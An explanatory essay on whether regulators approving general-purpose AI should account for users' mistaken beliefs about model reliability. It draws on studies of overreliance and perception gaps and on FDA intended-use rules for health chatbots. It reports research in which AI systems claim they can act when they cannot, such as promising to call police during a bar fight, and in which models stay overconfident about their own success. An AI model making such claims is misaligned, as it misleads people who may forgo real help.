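# How regulators should account for user misperception in approving general-purpose AI

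## What user misperception is and why it matters for approval

User misperception of an AI system is a mistaken belief about how well the system does a task. People may think a chatbot is more or less reliable than it is, and that belief can cause harm even when the software stays the same. Regulators who decide whether a product may go on sale mostly examine the product itself. For some products they also examine how buyers will understand it, and it is an open question whether they should do the same for general-purpose AI.

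In legal research, the same model can help or harm a lawyer depending on whether they understand its limits. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top tenth of test takers. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), confidence in this result led some lawyers to use the model in their work. Language models sometimes invent precedents. A lawyer who knows this can ask for relevant cases, look each one up and still save time, but one who takes the exam score as a measure of reliability may file the list unchecked. Some lawyers who used the model without adequate oversight faced professional consequences for its errors.

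OpenAI's figure was not false, although GPT-4 ranked much lower when researchers compared it with people who had passed the exam on their first attempt. The larger mistake was to infer from a good exam score that a citation exists, because the score is weak evidence of that.

### Terms

General-purpose AI means a model or system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that can do many different tasks and has no single stated use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly.

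The perception gap is the difference between how well a user believes a system will do a task and how well the system actually does it. For example, if a chatbot gives a genuine citation 95 times in 100, a lawyer who expects 100 has a perception gap of five points, an overestimation. A colleague who has read news stories about invented cases and expects only 50 has a gap of 45 points, an underestimation, and spends hours on work that the chatbot could have shortened. Someone who expects about 95 has a calibrated belief, meaning one that matches the real success rate.

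Overreliance means acting on a system's output with less checking than its real error rate calls for. If a chatbot invents 5% of its citations, and errors fall independently, the chance that a brief with twenty of its citations contains at least one invented citation is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. So a gap of five points between perceived and actual accuracy, which sounds small, is enough to get a lawyer into trouble.

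People can also rely too much on an AI system without misperceiving it. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. They report that participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and also when they held more favourable attitudes toward AI. We would expect the effect of attitudes if some people overestimate the system. But the effect of effort doesn't require a mistaken belief, so some overreliance would probably remain even if regulators could eliminate misperception.

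A perception gap always concerns a particular task. Suppose a user expects a chatbot to be 80% accurate on every task, when it is 99% accurate on summaries and 61% accurate on citations. The user's estimate matches the average but is 19 points too low for summaries and 19 points too high for citations. Bengio and colleagues call the performance of current systems "jagged" because leading models do well at some hard tasks and fail at some that look simpler. A single overall level of trust is therefore a poor guide to how well a system will do a given task.

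For that reason, surveys about AI errors are less reassuring than they appear. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Seventy percent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 11% found its results very trustworthy. Of those who answered a question about checking, roughly three quarters said they check the output at least some of the time. Most people evidently know that errors happen, but the survey did not measure whether they know which answers to doubt, which is harder. The figures on checking are also self-reported.

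Underestimation deserves more attention than it usually gets. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a discussion of AI in democratic deliberation, warns against judging the tools by adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen to make a system fail. Such failures can hide the ordinary settings in which the tools work acceptably. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes errors in both directions, with some people treating models as agents with beliefs and rights and others dismissing what they do as mere parroting. Progress in AI can itself produce underestimation. Hallucinations, or false or fabricated statements in a model's output, have generally become less likely, as Bengio and colleagues note, so a person whose opinion of AI is based on GPT-4 may now be too pessimistic. Underestimation complicates any remedy, because a warning that makes all readers equally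 more doubtful helps those who expect too much but harms those who already expect too little.

Official assessments have recognised user misperception from the start, but they have classified it in different ways. Bengio (2024), in the interim edition of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, treated it as a matter of "product functionality" and warned that misleading advertising could become a substantial source of risk. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* named technological limits and misconceptions about what models can do as two key causes of reliability failures. The 2026 edition treats misperception mainly as a matter of trust. Bengio and colleagues list users' tendency to trust confident-sounding outputs among the reasons why AI failures raise concerns that human error does not. They also discuss automation bias, the tendency to rely too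 much on automated output and discount contrary information, and mention accurate expectations of a system's performance as a possible remedy. They make no specific policy recommendations, so they leave open how rules for releasing AI should address the problem.

### Where mistaken beliefs come from

Users form beliefs about an AI system from at least four sources: the maker's claims, the product's name and design, the system's output about itself, and what they infer from a few trials.

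*LLMs in the Real World* (2026), a paper on language models in emergency settings, argues that most consumers have little but promotional material to go by when choosing among products sold as "AI". Some of that material is false, and ordinary advertising law can deal with it. The bar exam result is harder to deal with, because OpenAI could defend the number and readers still drew the wrong conclusion from it.

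A product's name can imply something that its manual contradicts. This is the complaint in the best-known dispute over driver assistance (a system that steers, brakes and accelerates while the human driver must keep watching). A product's design can also mislead users, even if nothing is promised. Coglianese and Crum (2025) observe in *Regulating Multifunctionality* that language models' prose is so close to human writing that users often forget it may be inaccurate. An invented case can read as fluently and sound as certain as a real one in the same paragraph.

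A system's own output about its abilities can also mislead users. In *Protective Capacity Hallucination*, Lee (2026) gave eight models the role of assistant in places such as a water park, a bar and a library, without stating what the assistant could and could not do. The models then received an account of an injury or a dispute, either from one person or as a live exchange between the parties. Across 13,600 sessions, Lee counted the responses in which a model presented itself as taking, or able to take, an action beyond its abilities, such as calling the police. In a bar fight with both parties talking, seven of the eight models did this in at least 98% of sessions, and GPT-5.6 did it in 61%. In scenes of conflict between intimate partners, which published safety policies explicitly cover, no model went above 40% and most stayed near zero.

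An injured customer who reads that the police are on their way may not call them. Lee tested models, not readers, so the number of customers who would believe this is unknown. The statement might also be true in a bar that had connected its assistant to a telephone line. Still, the results give little reason to trust what a chatbot says it can do. Its predictions of its own success are not much more reliable. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model tested remained overconfident after repeated failures, though some, particularly Claude models, became much less so.

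Users' own trials can be the most trustworthy source for a narrow tool, but even then a short trial can easily miss errors. Someone who tries the citation chatbot from the earlier example on ten questions, with one citation each, has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of seeing no invented case. Ten flawless answers rule out, at the 95% confidence level, only error rates above about 26%, and only for questions like those ten. A user of a general-purpose system moves on to different questions, choosing them partly by what the earlier answers seemed to show. Researchers have modelled this process formally.

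Longer use does not necessarily correct users' misperception. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes the concept of "calibration debt", in which satisfactory answers raise people's reliance faster than the evidence warrants, and severe failures are too rare to bring it back down. The concept has not been measured, but it fits a comment by one of the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), who thought that people lose their suspicion over time because the systems are nearly accurate. If so, better models will make errors rarer but leave users less prepared for those that remain. Usefulness may add to the effect. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, people who thought generative AI very or extremely useful had about 21 times the odds of placing high trust in its results, compared with people who thought it not useful. The direction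 of cause is unclear, since trust may also make a tool seem useful.

The maker controls some of these sources much more than others. It writes the advertisements and picks the name. It can also shape, imperfectly, what the model states about itself through training and instructions. It has hardly any control over which few questions a new user tries first. A rule that covers only marketing would therefore miss much of the problem.

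### What a release rule can examine

A regulator deciding on a release can look at what the system can do, what its maker claims, and what users come to believe. It would study capability by running the system on tasks, and check claims by comparing the maker's statements with the results. To study beliefs, someone has to give likely users the product and its label and find out what they expect. Users can have false beliefs even when the system performs well and its maker's claims are accurate. For example, GPT-4 did well on the bar exam and OpenAI described the score accurately, but some lawyers still drew the wrong conclusion.

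When a product has one stated use, the three examinations all concern the same number. Coglianese and Crum give the example of an AI tool that classifies cancerous tumours. Suppose its maker states that it finds 90% of tumours on a certain kind of scan. The regulator can run it on scans with known diagnoses, compare the result with the brochure, and ask radiologists who have read the label what share they expect it to find. If the tool does find 90% and the radiologists answer 99%, the perception gap is nine percentage points, and the maker can rewrite the label and try again.

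*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why the capability test works so well for a system built for one task. Evaluators have an obvious target and a limited range of inputs, and others can reproduce the result. The stated use also makes it easier to study users' beliefs, because the regulator knows what to ask.

General-purpose AI has no such anchor. Coglianese and Crum compare it to a Swiss army knife, whose uses nobody can fully list in advance, and cite a study that found at least a hundred categories of use for large language models. Each category contains many different tasks, so there are easily thousands of individual uses. Evaluators rely on benchmarks to measure capability, but Wang and colleagues consider the link between benchmark results and performance on real tasks often quite tenuous. The maker may also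 have made no claims about the use in question. If it advertises a helpful assistant and never mentions legal citations, the regulator has no claim to check, even though lawyers ask the assistant for cases. Users' beliefs are even harder to measure. A study with 300 participants for each of a hundred categories would need 30,000 people for one release, and would still mix easy and hard tasks within every category.

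A regulator could test a sample of uses, picking the common or the dangerous ones, but the results would depend heavily on the choice and could be badly misleading. In Lee's experiment, someone who tested only the scenes of partner conflict would have seen few false claims of action from most of the models and would have missed the false claims in the bar scene.

Wang and colleagues instead conclude from these difficulties that rules should target particular uses and their effects and leave the model itself mostly alone. This is persuasive when a company builds a legal drafting tool on a general model, because the tool has a stated use and the regulator can again carry out the three examinations. It helps less when a lawyer uses an ordinary chatbot, because there is no legal product for the regulator to examine. Coglianese and Crum favour management-based regulation, which requires developers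 and users to find and manage a system's risks without prescribing how. Such a rule could easily include a duty on developers to find out what their users believe.

Approval is permission from a public authority that a product needs before anyone may sell or release it. Drugs normally need approval before sale. Cars need it in the European Union, where an authority certifies each type of vehicle, while carmakers in the United States certify their own cars against federal standards. Neither the EU nor the United States has a standing approval procedure for general-purpose AI, though members of Congress have proposed bills that would create one. If governments introduce approval for general-purpose AI, should it depend on the perception gap as well as on capability?

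The United States has so far intervened case by case. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess the model's capabilities. OpenAI released the model publicly on July 9, 2026. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models over their cyber capabilities. In both cases, the stated concern was what the models could do.

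## An experiment on how people judge what a language model can do

Regulators choose the questions when they test a language model, but once it is on sale, users mostly ask it questions they expect it to answer correctly. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) showed that, because of this difference, one model can beat another on every possible test and still be right less often in use. They also ran a large survey to find out how people decide what a model can do.

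### Fixed questions and chosen questions

Call the model f, a question x and the model's answer f(x). The function t(x, f(x)) equals 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A benchmark gives each question a fixed weight p(x), and the model's score is

Σ p(x) t(x, f(x)).

With 100 equally weighted questions, each weight is 0.01 and the sum is simply the share of right answers. To describe performance in use, Vafa and colleagues replace p(x) with h(x|f), the share of question x among the questions that people actually give to model f:

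Σ h(x|f) t(x, f(x)).

The only change is that the weights now depend on the model. A better model gets more answers right, which raises t. But it may also lead people to ask different questions, including ones it can't answer.

Their example compares two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn earlier. The second model is at least as good on every question, so it "dominates" the first. On a test with 100 questions of each kind, the first model would score 33% and the second 67%.

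Suppose a user tries both models. They notice that the first can only do arithmetic, so they use it only for that and get a right answer every time. They see the second solve multivariable problems and conclude that it can do all mathematics. They then give it all three kinds of question and it is right 67% of the time, so the better model is less accurate in use.

The user of the second model still gets 200 right answers instead of 100, but also gets 100 wrong ones. The user is worse off only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good. A wrong legal citation could plausibly do that much harm, but a bad idea for a birthday present probably wouldn't.

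Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible for any pair of models in which one dominates the other, provided that neither is always right or always wrong. This is because people could happen to give the better model only questions that it gets wrong. The proof doesn't show how common reversals are, which depends on how people actually choose their questions. A benchmark can't measure how common they are, but a trial in which people write their own questions, such as the Oxford trial of health chatbots, comes closer.

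Vafa and colleagues' theory also assumes that people choose what to use a model for based on how likely they think it is to answer correctly. This leaves out habit and convenience. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports an experiment in which almost no participants said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", yet 54% did so when given the task. More than a fifth used it to work out what day it will be two days after Monday. A regulator who surveyed people about their intended uses would therefore miss some of the real ones.

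### What the survey found

Vafa and colleagues define the human generalization function, b(x|x′, f), as a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly after the person has seen its answer to a different question, x′.

The participants in the experiment came from Prolific, an online platform for recruiting research subjects. Each participant first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered another question, and could revise their estimate. The difference between the two estimates measures the effect of seeing that answer. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, one covering academic and professional subjects and the other covering tasks that are hard for language models. The survey did not name any model.

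In a pilot, for most pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one changed nobody's beliefs about how the model would do on the other. This is reasonable, since a right answer about a television sitcom is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change beliefs, and concentrated on those pairs over seven rounds, ending up with 18,972 examples. Because of this selection, the data can't be used to estimate how often a single answer changes beliefs in ordinary use, but they contain many cases in which it did.

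The changes in belief were fairly predictable. Given one pair that had changed beliefs and one that had not, BERT scored the first higher 81% of the time. A baseline that used only whether the model's answer was right did so 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. BERT's predictions also suggest that wrong answers change beliefs more often than right ones. The average predicted chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

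Some of these generalizations were reasonable but wrong. Participants who saw a correct calculation of an economic quantity became more confident of a correct answer to a basic arithmetic problem. Llama-2 (70B), a model that Meta released in 2023, calculated the economic quantity correctly but got the arithmetic problem wrong. It also kept track of players changing positions in one football puzzle but failed a nearly identical one.

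In the last step, Vafa and colleagues compared eight models by how well people's expectations matched what each could do. If the model answers a question correctly, the score for that question is b, the probability the person gave to a correct answer. If it answers wrongly, the score is α(1 − b). The researchers add up these scores and rescale the total to lie between 0 and 1. α sets how much wrong answers count, and each value corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when their confidence is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99.

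| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models at the 50% threshold and lowest at 99%, where Alpaca, one of the smallest, scored highest. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

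I̶t is easy to read too much into this.

The order at the 99% threshold may be partly chance, because the gap between first and last place is only 0.013, compared with 0.103 at the 50% threshold, and the scores come from 500 sampled pairs of questions. GPT-4 still led at 90%, which is already a demanding standard.

The 99% score also measures something narrower than how dangerous a model is to use. It counts a wrong answer 99 times as much as a right one, so it is close to people's average doubt that the model would correctly answer the questions it got wrong. By this calculation, people gave those questions a little over a 60% chance of a right answer on average, for both GPT-4 and Alpaca. Because of the rescaling, the score doesn't depend on how many questions the model got wrong. If one model fails 20 questions in 100 and another fails 60, the first causes far less misplaced trust in total,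 but the two can have the same score. So the finding is that people were no better at anticipating GPT-4's errors than those of much weaker models. That matters for approval, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 was the riskier model to use.

Another limit is that the beliefs in this last step are BERT's predictions of what people would think, not people's answers. Each judgment also followed a single answer, while real users see many. The models are old, and there seems to be no direct replication with models from 2025 or 2026. Current models rarely fail at basic arithmetic, so the particular mistakes are out of date, but the general problem may remain. *the 99th percentile illusion in ai*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a February 2026 evaluation of 14 frontier models by Rabanser and colleagues, in which accuracy improved significantly across generations but consistency from run to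 run barely improved. If a model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, one good answer is weak evidence that it will answer even that question well again.

### Judging a machine by human standards

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people generalize in ways that don't fit the model because they treat it like a person. A person who solves a hard problem can usually solve an easy one, and a person who fails an easy problem is probably weak overall. Dreyfuss and Raux call the habit of applying this reasoning to AI "human projection".

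The experiment used 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from an international school assessment. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, got 82% right and people got 67%. ChatGPT's success had no relation to how hard people found a problem, but participants expected it to do worse on harder ones. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, participants lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's chance of success by about 3 points, compared with 6.5 points for a randomly chosen human. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed a problem that people find easy than after it failed a hard one.

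Errors that a person would be unlikely to make can turn people away from a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux ran a field experiment with Dewey, a parenting-advice chatbot whose answers are mostly accurate. They showed parents and expectant parents real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. Two groups saw equally useless answers, but one group saw mistakes that a person might more plausibly make. For example, a person who is asked which car seat to buy might mistakenly explain where to install it, but would be unlikely to talk about baby food. Of the participants who saw the less human errors, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable ones.

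*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment with partly different results. The researchers showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, controlling how many attempts failed and whether the failures fell on the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid money for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded. Failures on simple diagrams lowered the average bid to $0.23, and failures on complex ones lowered it to $0.25, a difference that chance could easily produce. Failures on simple diagrams did lower participants' general expectations of AI somewhat more than failures on complex ones. So people may draw the inference that Dreyfuss and Raux describe without acting on it much, at least when the pattern of errors is easy to see.

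People also project their preferences onto language models. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment from January 2025 in which 300 people made nine economic decisions and then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user. In one decision, participants could give away some of 100 tokens, and the recipient got two for each token given. They gave 29 on average and predicted that GPT-4o would give 33, but it gave 64. In a prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate, 57% of participants cooperated. They predicted a rate of 51% for GPT-4o, but its actual rate was 10%. Participants expected GPT-4o to choose roughly as people do in both decisions, but it was more generous in the first and less cooperative in the second.

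In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also projected their own tastes, so those who gave more away expected GPT-4o to do the same. The perception gap is harder for a regulator to deal with here because these decisions have no right answer, so a maker can't publish an error rate for them as it can for citations.

The text of an answer can mislead people too. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to judge from a model's explanation how likely its answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions probably explains part of the overestimate. The researchers deliberately included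 many that the models were unsure about, and the models got only about half of the multiple-choice questions right, so someone who expected their usual accuracy would have guessed too high.

That choice can't explain a second result. When participants read ordinary explanations for one right and one wrong answer, they had more confidence in the right one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. The models therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt that their explanations did not convey. Longer explanations made matters slightly worse by raising people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence (such as "I am not sure" when confidence was low), people judged the model's answers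 better, but their own answers to the questions did not improve.

### Whether experience corrects beliefs

If users learn over time what a system can do, a regulator could wait for that to happen instead of trying to close the perception gap.

In the most direct test, by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a mathematics problem to ChatGPT or to a human, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. Half the problems were easy for people and half were hard. People solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, while ChatGPT solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to use ChatGPT only for the hard ones. Even after 60 rounds of feedback, 34% of participants chose ChatGPT for both kinds. This mistake caused only about one extra failure in every eight easy problems.

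Presentation made a large difference. Those participants had seen a version of ChatGPT with a name and a typewriter effect. When Dreyfuss and Raux presented the same system to others as a "black box", only 15% chose it for everything. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that a maker's design choices can affect how well users learn from experience.

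Anthis and colleagues found that people respond to errors, but only slightly. Participants who saw one failure in ten bid $0.27 on average, and those who saw five bid $0.21. The reward was $0.50, so someone who took the observed success rate at face value and didn't mind risk would have bid $0.45 in the first case and $0.25 in the second. A drop of 40 percentage points in reliability should therefore have lowered bids by 20 cents, but it lowered them by 6. Participants also had to write the prompts themselves, so low bids may partly reflect doubts about their own skill. Those doubts could explain why people seemed to underestimate the reliable tool by bidding too little for it.

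Everyday experience doesn't seem to do better. He and colleagues found no evidence that people with more exposure to generative AI predicted GPT-4o's choices more accurately, and little sign that they projected their own tastes less. This is weak evidence that experience doesn't help, because it only compares people who happened to have more or less of it, and a typical user may never see how a chatbot plays a prisoner's dilemma. Still, there is no better evidence here that experience does help.

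People can also misjudge how AI affects their own performance. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites a 2025 randomised experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Experienced software developers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. The tools made them 19% slower, and afterwards the developers still believed that they had saved time, even though they were doing familiar work and could have timed themselves. Current tools are much better, so the slowdown may well have gone, but the developers' failure to notice it is more relevant to approval.

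A study led by Aalto University in Finland found something similar for reasoning tests. According to Live Science's *The more that people use AI*, 500 people worked on logical reasoning tasks from the US law school admission test, half of them with ChatGPT. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that ChatGPT users across the board overestimated how well they had done. The researchers had expected growing familiarity with AI to make people better at judging their own results.

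Qi and Wang say such errors persist partly because people use a general-purpose system for many different tasks, and partly because new models arrive before people have learned about the old ones. Feedback is also selective, because someone who ignores a model's advice often never finds out whether it was right. For example, a doctor who overrules a diagnostic tool they distrust may get little evidence that would change their mind. Selective feedback mainly preserves underestimation, because people who rely on a tool have more chances to see it fail.

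### When overestimation makes a better model worse

The example from Vafa and colleagues concerns which questions people ask, while Qi and Wang study how carefully people check the answers. Their "scaling paradox" is a mathematical model of a worker who uses AI to complete projects, and it includes no new data.

Each project takes a fixed setup time t₀. The AI then succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−αs), where s is its scale and α is how well scale translates into success on this kind of work (a different α from the one in the survey). The worker spends time t reviewing the result and, if it is wrong, fixes it with probability 1 − e^(−t). A project therefore succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−αs−t). With a total of C hours, the worker can do C/(t + t₀) projects, so the expected number of successes is

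(1 − e^(−αs−t)) × C/(t + t₀).

More review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The worker knows s but has to guess α, and chooses the t that would give the best result if the guess were correct. The worker therefore reviews too little if they overestimate α and too much if they underestimate it.

The formula gives the following numbers of successful projects if setup takes one hour, each worker has 100 hours, and the mistaken workers think α is three times or one third of its true value.

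| AI's success rate alone | Accurate worker | Overestimating worker | Underestimating worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.8 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| 20% | 35.6 | 22.6 | 35.2 |
| 40% | 42.8 | 40.0 | 39.9 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 43.1 |

With the AI that succeeds 20% of the time, the accurate worker reviews each result for about 49 minutes, does 55 projects and succeeds at 64% of them. The overestimating worker thinks the AI succeeds 49% of the time, reviews each result for about three minutes and does 96 projects, of which only 24% succeed. This worker would have done better with no AI. The underestimating worker loses almost nothing at this success rate and keeps gaining as the AI improves, though more slowly than the accurate worker.

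Qi and Wang prove that this pattern is general. A larger model never worsens joint results when people underestimate the AI, but it does over some range of scale when they overestimate it by more than a certain threshold. This harm disappears once the AI is good enough. In the last row, checking is no longer worth the time, so the worker who overestimates the AI does as well as possible, and underestimating it does more harm.

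That last result depends on an assumption that is unrealistic for many professions. In this model, a failed project earns nothing but carries no penalty, so the ideal worker stops checking the AI's work when it is right half the time. A lawyer who stopped checking at that point would soon lose their licence. If failures carried a penalty, checking would remain worthwhile at much higher levels of capability, and overestimation would probably remain harmful at those levels too.

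He and colleagues reach a similar result for decisions that people hand over entirely to an AI. In their model, a user's loss is the square of the distance between the choice made and the choice they would want. Suppose that a default choice, made without studying the problem, has an average loss of 1, and that the user expects the AI to be off by only half as much as it really is. If the AI is off by 2.1, the user expects a loss of 1.05², or about 1.10, which is worse than the default, and sensibly keeps the decision. If a new version is off by 1.9, the user expects a loss of about 0.90 and hands the decision over whenever the effort of studying the problem would be a greater loss than that. The real loss is 1.9², or 3.61, so the user is worse off even though the AI has improved on every problem.

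Both models imply that a regulator could increase harm by approving a more capable version of an existing product, even if the new version passes every test that the old one passed. Neither model establishes how often this happens, which would require measuring what users believe about each version and how much they check.

### Models that claim abilities they lack

A user who doubts their own judgment might ask the system what it can do. As described in the previous section, the answers are often wrong, and greater capability doesn't reliably fix this. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, more capable Claude models were better at predicting their own success, but Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. In one of the experiments, the weakest model, GPT-4o, was the only one to reduce its overconfidence substantially.

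Lee's experiment with assistants in public places shows how easily a user could generalize wrongly from a system's good behaviour. In the bar fight, most models made false claims almost every time when both parties were talking. When a single customer described the same fight afterwards, Claude Sonnet 5 made such a claim in 1% of sessions and GPT-5.6 in none. The two versions had the same injuries and accusations and differed only in the form of the conversation.

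Some models became more accurate when someone who could really help was present, but others did not. In one scene, an aircraft crew member spilled hot coffee on a passenger and asked the assistant for advice. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 never claimed to act themselves. Grok 4.5 claimed to act in every session, although it had never done so when the passenger told the story alone. In another response that Lee quotes, an assistant offered to fan someone's arm with its hand.

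Few passengers would believe in the hand. A promise to call the police is much more believable. A bar owner who had tried the assistant with one customer's story, and seen it give sensible advice, would have little reason to expect it to make that promise in the middle of a fight.

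## Health chatbots and the intended-use rule for medical devices

In the United States, a company that sells software for detecting skin cancer needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company whose general chatbot gives an opinion on a photograph of a mole has so far not needed it. The difference is intended use, which means the use a maker claims for its product or otherwise shows it has in mind. Users' beliefs about what the product can do affect the decision only indirectly, if at all.

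### How US law identifies a medical device

The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a guidance document for makers of low-risk products, quotes the statutory definition of a device. An article is a device if it is "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in curing, treating or preventing disease, or if it is meant to affect the structure or function of the body. The same program can therefore be a device or not, depending on its intended use. An app that stores dated photographs of a person's skin is probably not a device, but it becomes one if its maker sells it for spotting melanoma.

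21 CFR 801.4, *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR, 2021), governs how the FDA establishes a product's purpose. It equates intended use with the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the label, so the FDA doesn't have to prove what anyone privately thought. The agency can rely on labels, advertisements, spoken statements, the product's design, and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. The company's knowledge that people use the product for a purpose it isn't labeled or advertised for can also be evidence.

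If the FDA has authorised a device for one use, the company's knowledge that doctors use it for another is not enough by itself to show that the company intends the second use. This limit protects ordinary off-label medicine. As written, it does not cover products that the FDA has never authorised or exempted, or use by patients on their own.

The regulation took this form in 2021. According to *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, promotional claims were no longer central to the decision, and the FDA said it could consider any relevant evidence. If the skin app's label called it a photo diary but its advertisements showed it finding a tumour, the FDA could rely on the advertisements.

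In 2016, Congress changed the definition of a medical device to exclude some software that has a health purpose. Software for encouraging a healthy lifestyle is not a device if it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. Software that advises health professionals is not a device if it meets four conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as lab results and treatment guidelines, and it must support the professional's judgment without replacing it. It must also let the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

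This last condition is closely related to overreliance. The FDA justifies its reading of the condition partly by automation bias, and it treats software for urgent decisions as failing because a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to check. It adds that developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the condition. So whether software for doctors counts as a device already depends partly on how they are likely to rely on it.

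Even if a product is a device and no exclusion applies, the FDA may announce that it will not enforce the rules for products of that kind. Otherwise the maker must register and list the device, control the quality of its production and report serious injuries. Whether the FDA reviews a device before sale depends on its risk class. Most class I devices need no review, makers of most class II devices must show that they are substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, and class III devices generally need full approval based on evidence of safety and effectiveness. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take a separate route called De Novo. The label must normally give directions that a layperson can follow safely, and it is illegal to sell a device with a false or misleading label. For some home-use products, makers also test whether buyers understand the label.

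These duties apply only if a product is found to be intended for medical use. If a company's product falls outside the definition of a medical device, the FDA has no label to review.

### A chatbot that disclaims medical use

Suppose a company offers a general chatbot and states in its terms that the chatbot is not for diagnosis or treatment. A user describes chest pain and asks what to do, and the chatbot lists possible causes and suggests waiting until morning.

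The exclusion for clinical software covers only advice to professionals, so it doesn't help the company. The FDA states that software functions that support or give recommendations to patients or caregivers meet the definition of a device. The lifestyle exclusion doesn't help either, since the answer concerns a possible heart attack. The company's position therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that it never intended the chatbot for this use. The disclaimer in its terms supports that claim but is not conclusive under the regulation.

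The claim has held up in practice. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's purview. The agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI component, and a spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive that none was a generative AI device. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Innolitics, appears to contradict this. It cites UpDoc, a product that includes a language model and was cleared by the FDA in December 2025. The two accounts may differ only in what they count as a generative AI device, since Innolitics itself describes UpDoc as a conversational layer around a fixed medical protocol.

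In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its policy on software near the boundary. It issued new versions of both guidance documents on January 6 and reissued the clinical one on January 29. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency did not ask for public comment first, which was unusual for changes of this size. They quote Martin Makary, then FDA commissioner, saying the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

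The clinical guidance now lets software give a doctor a single recommendation when only one is medically appropriate. The FDA still considers that such software fails the third condition, but it does not intend to enforce the device rules against it if it meets the others. For example, a program may estimate a patient's future risk of heart disease from their weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts an event within the next 24 hours, it remains under FDA oversight.

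The wellness guidance lets companies show consumers more bodily measurements. The FDA gives the example of a sensor for elite athletes that estimates electrolytes, lactate and haemoglobin. The maker labels it for fitness only and disclaims any use in diagnosis, and the FDA accepts it as a wellness product if the maker has validated the values. Even with a disclaimer, a product loses wellness status if its labelling, advertising, user interface or functionality refers to specific diseases or includes guidance meant to direct treatment.

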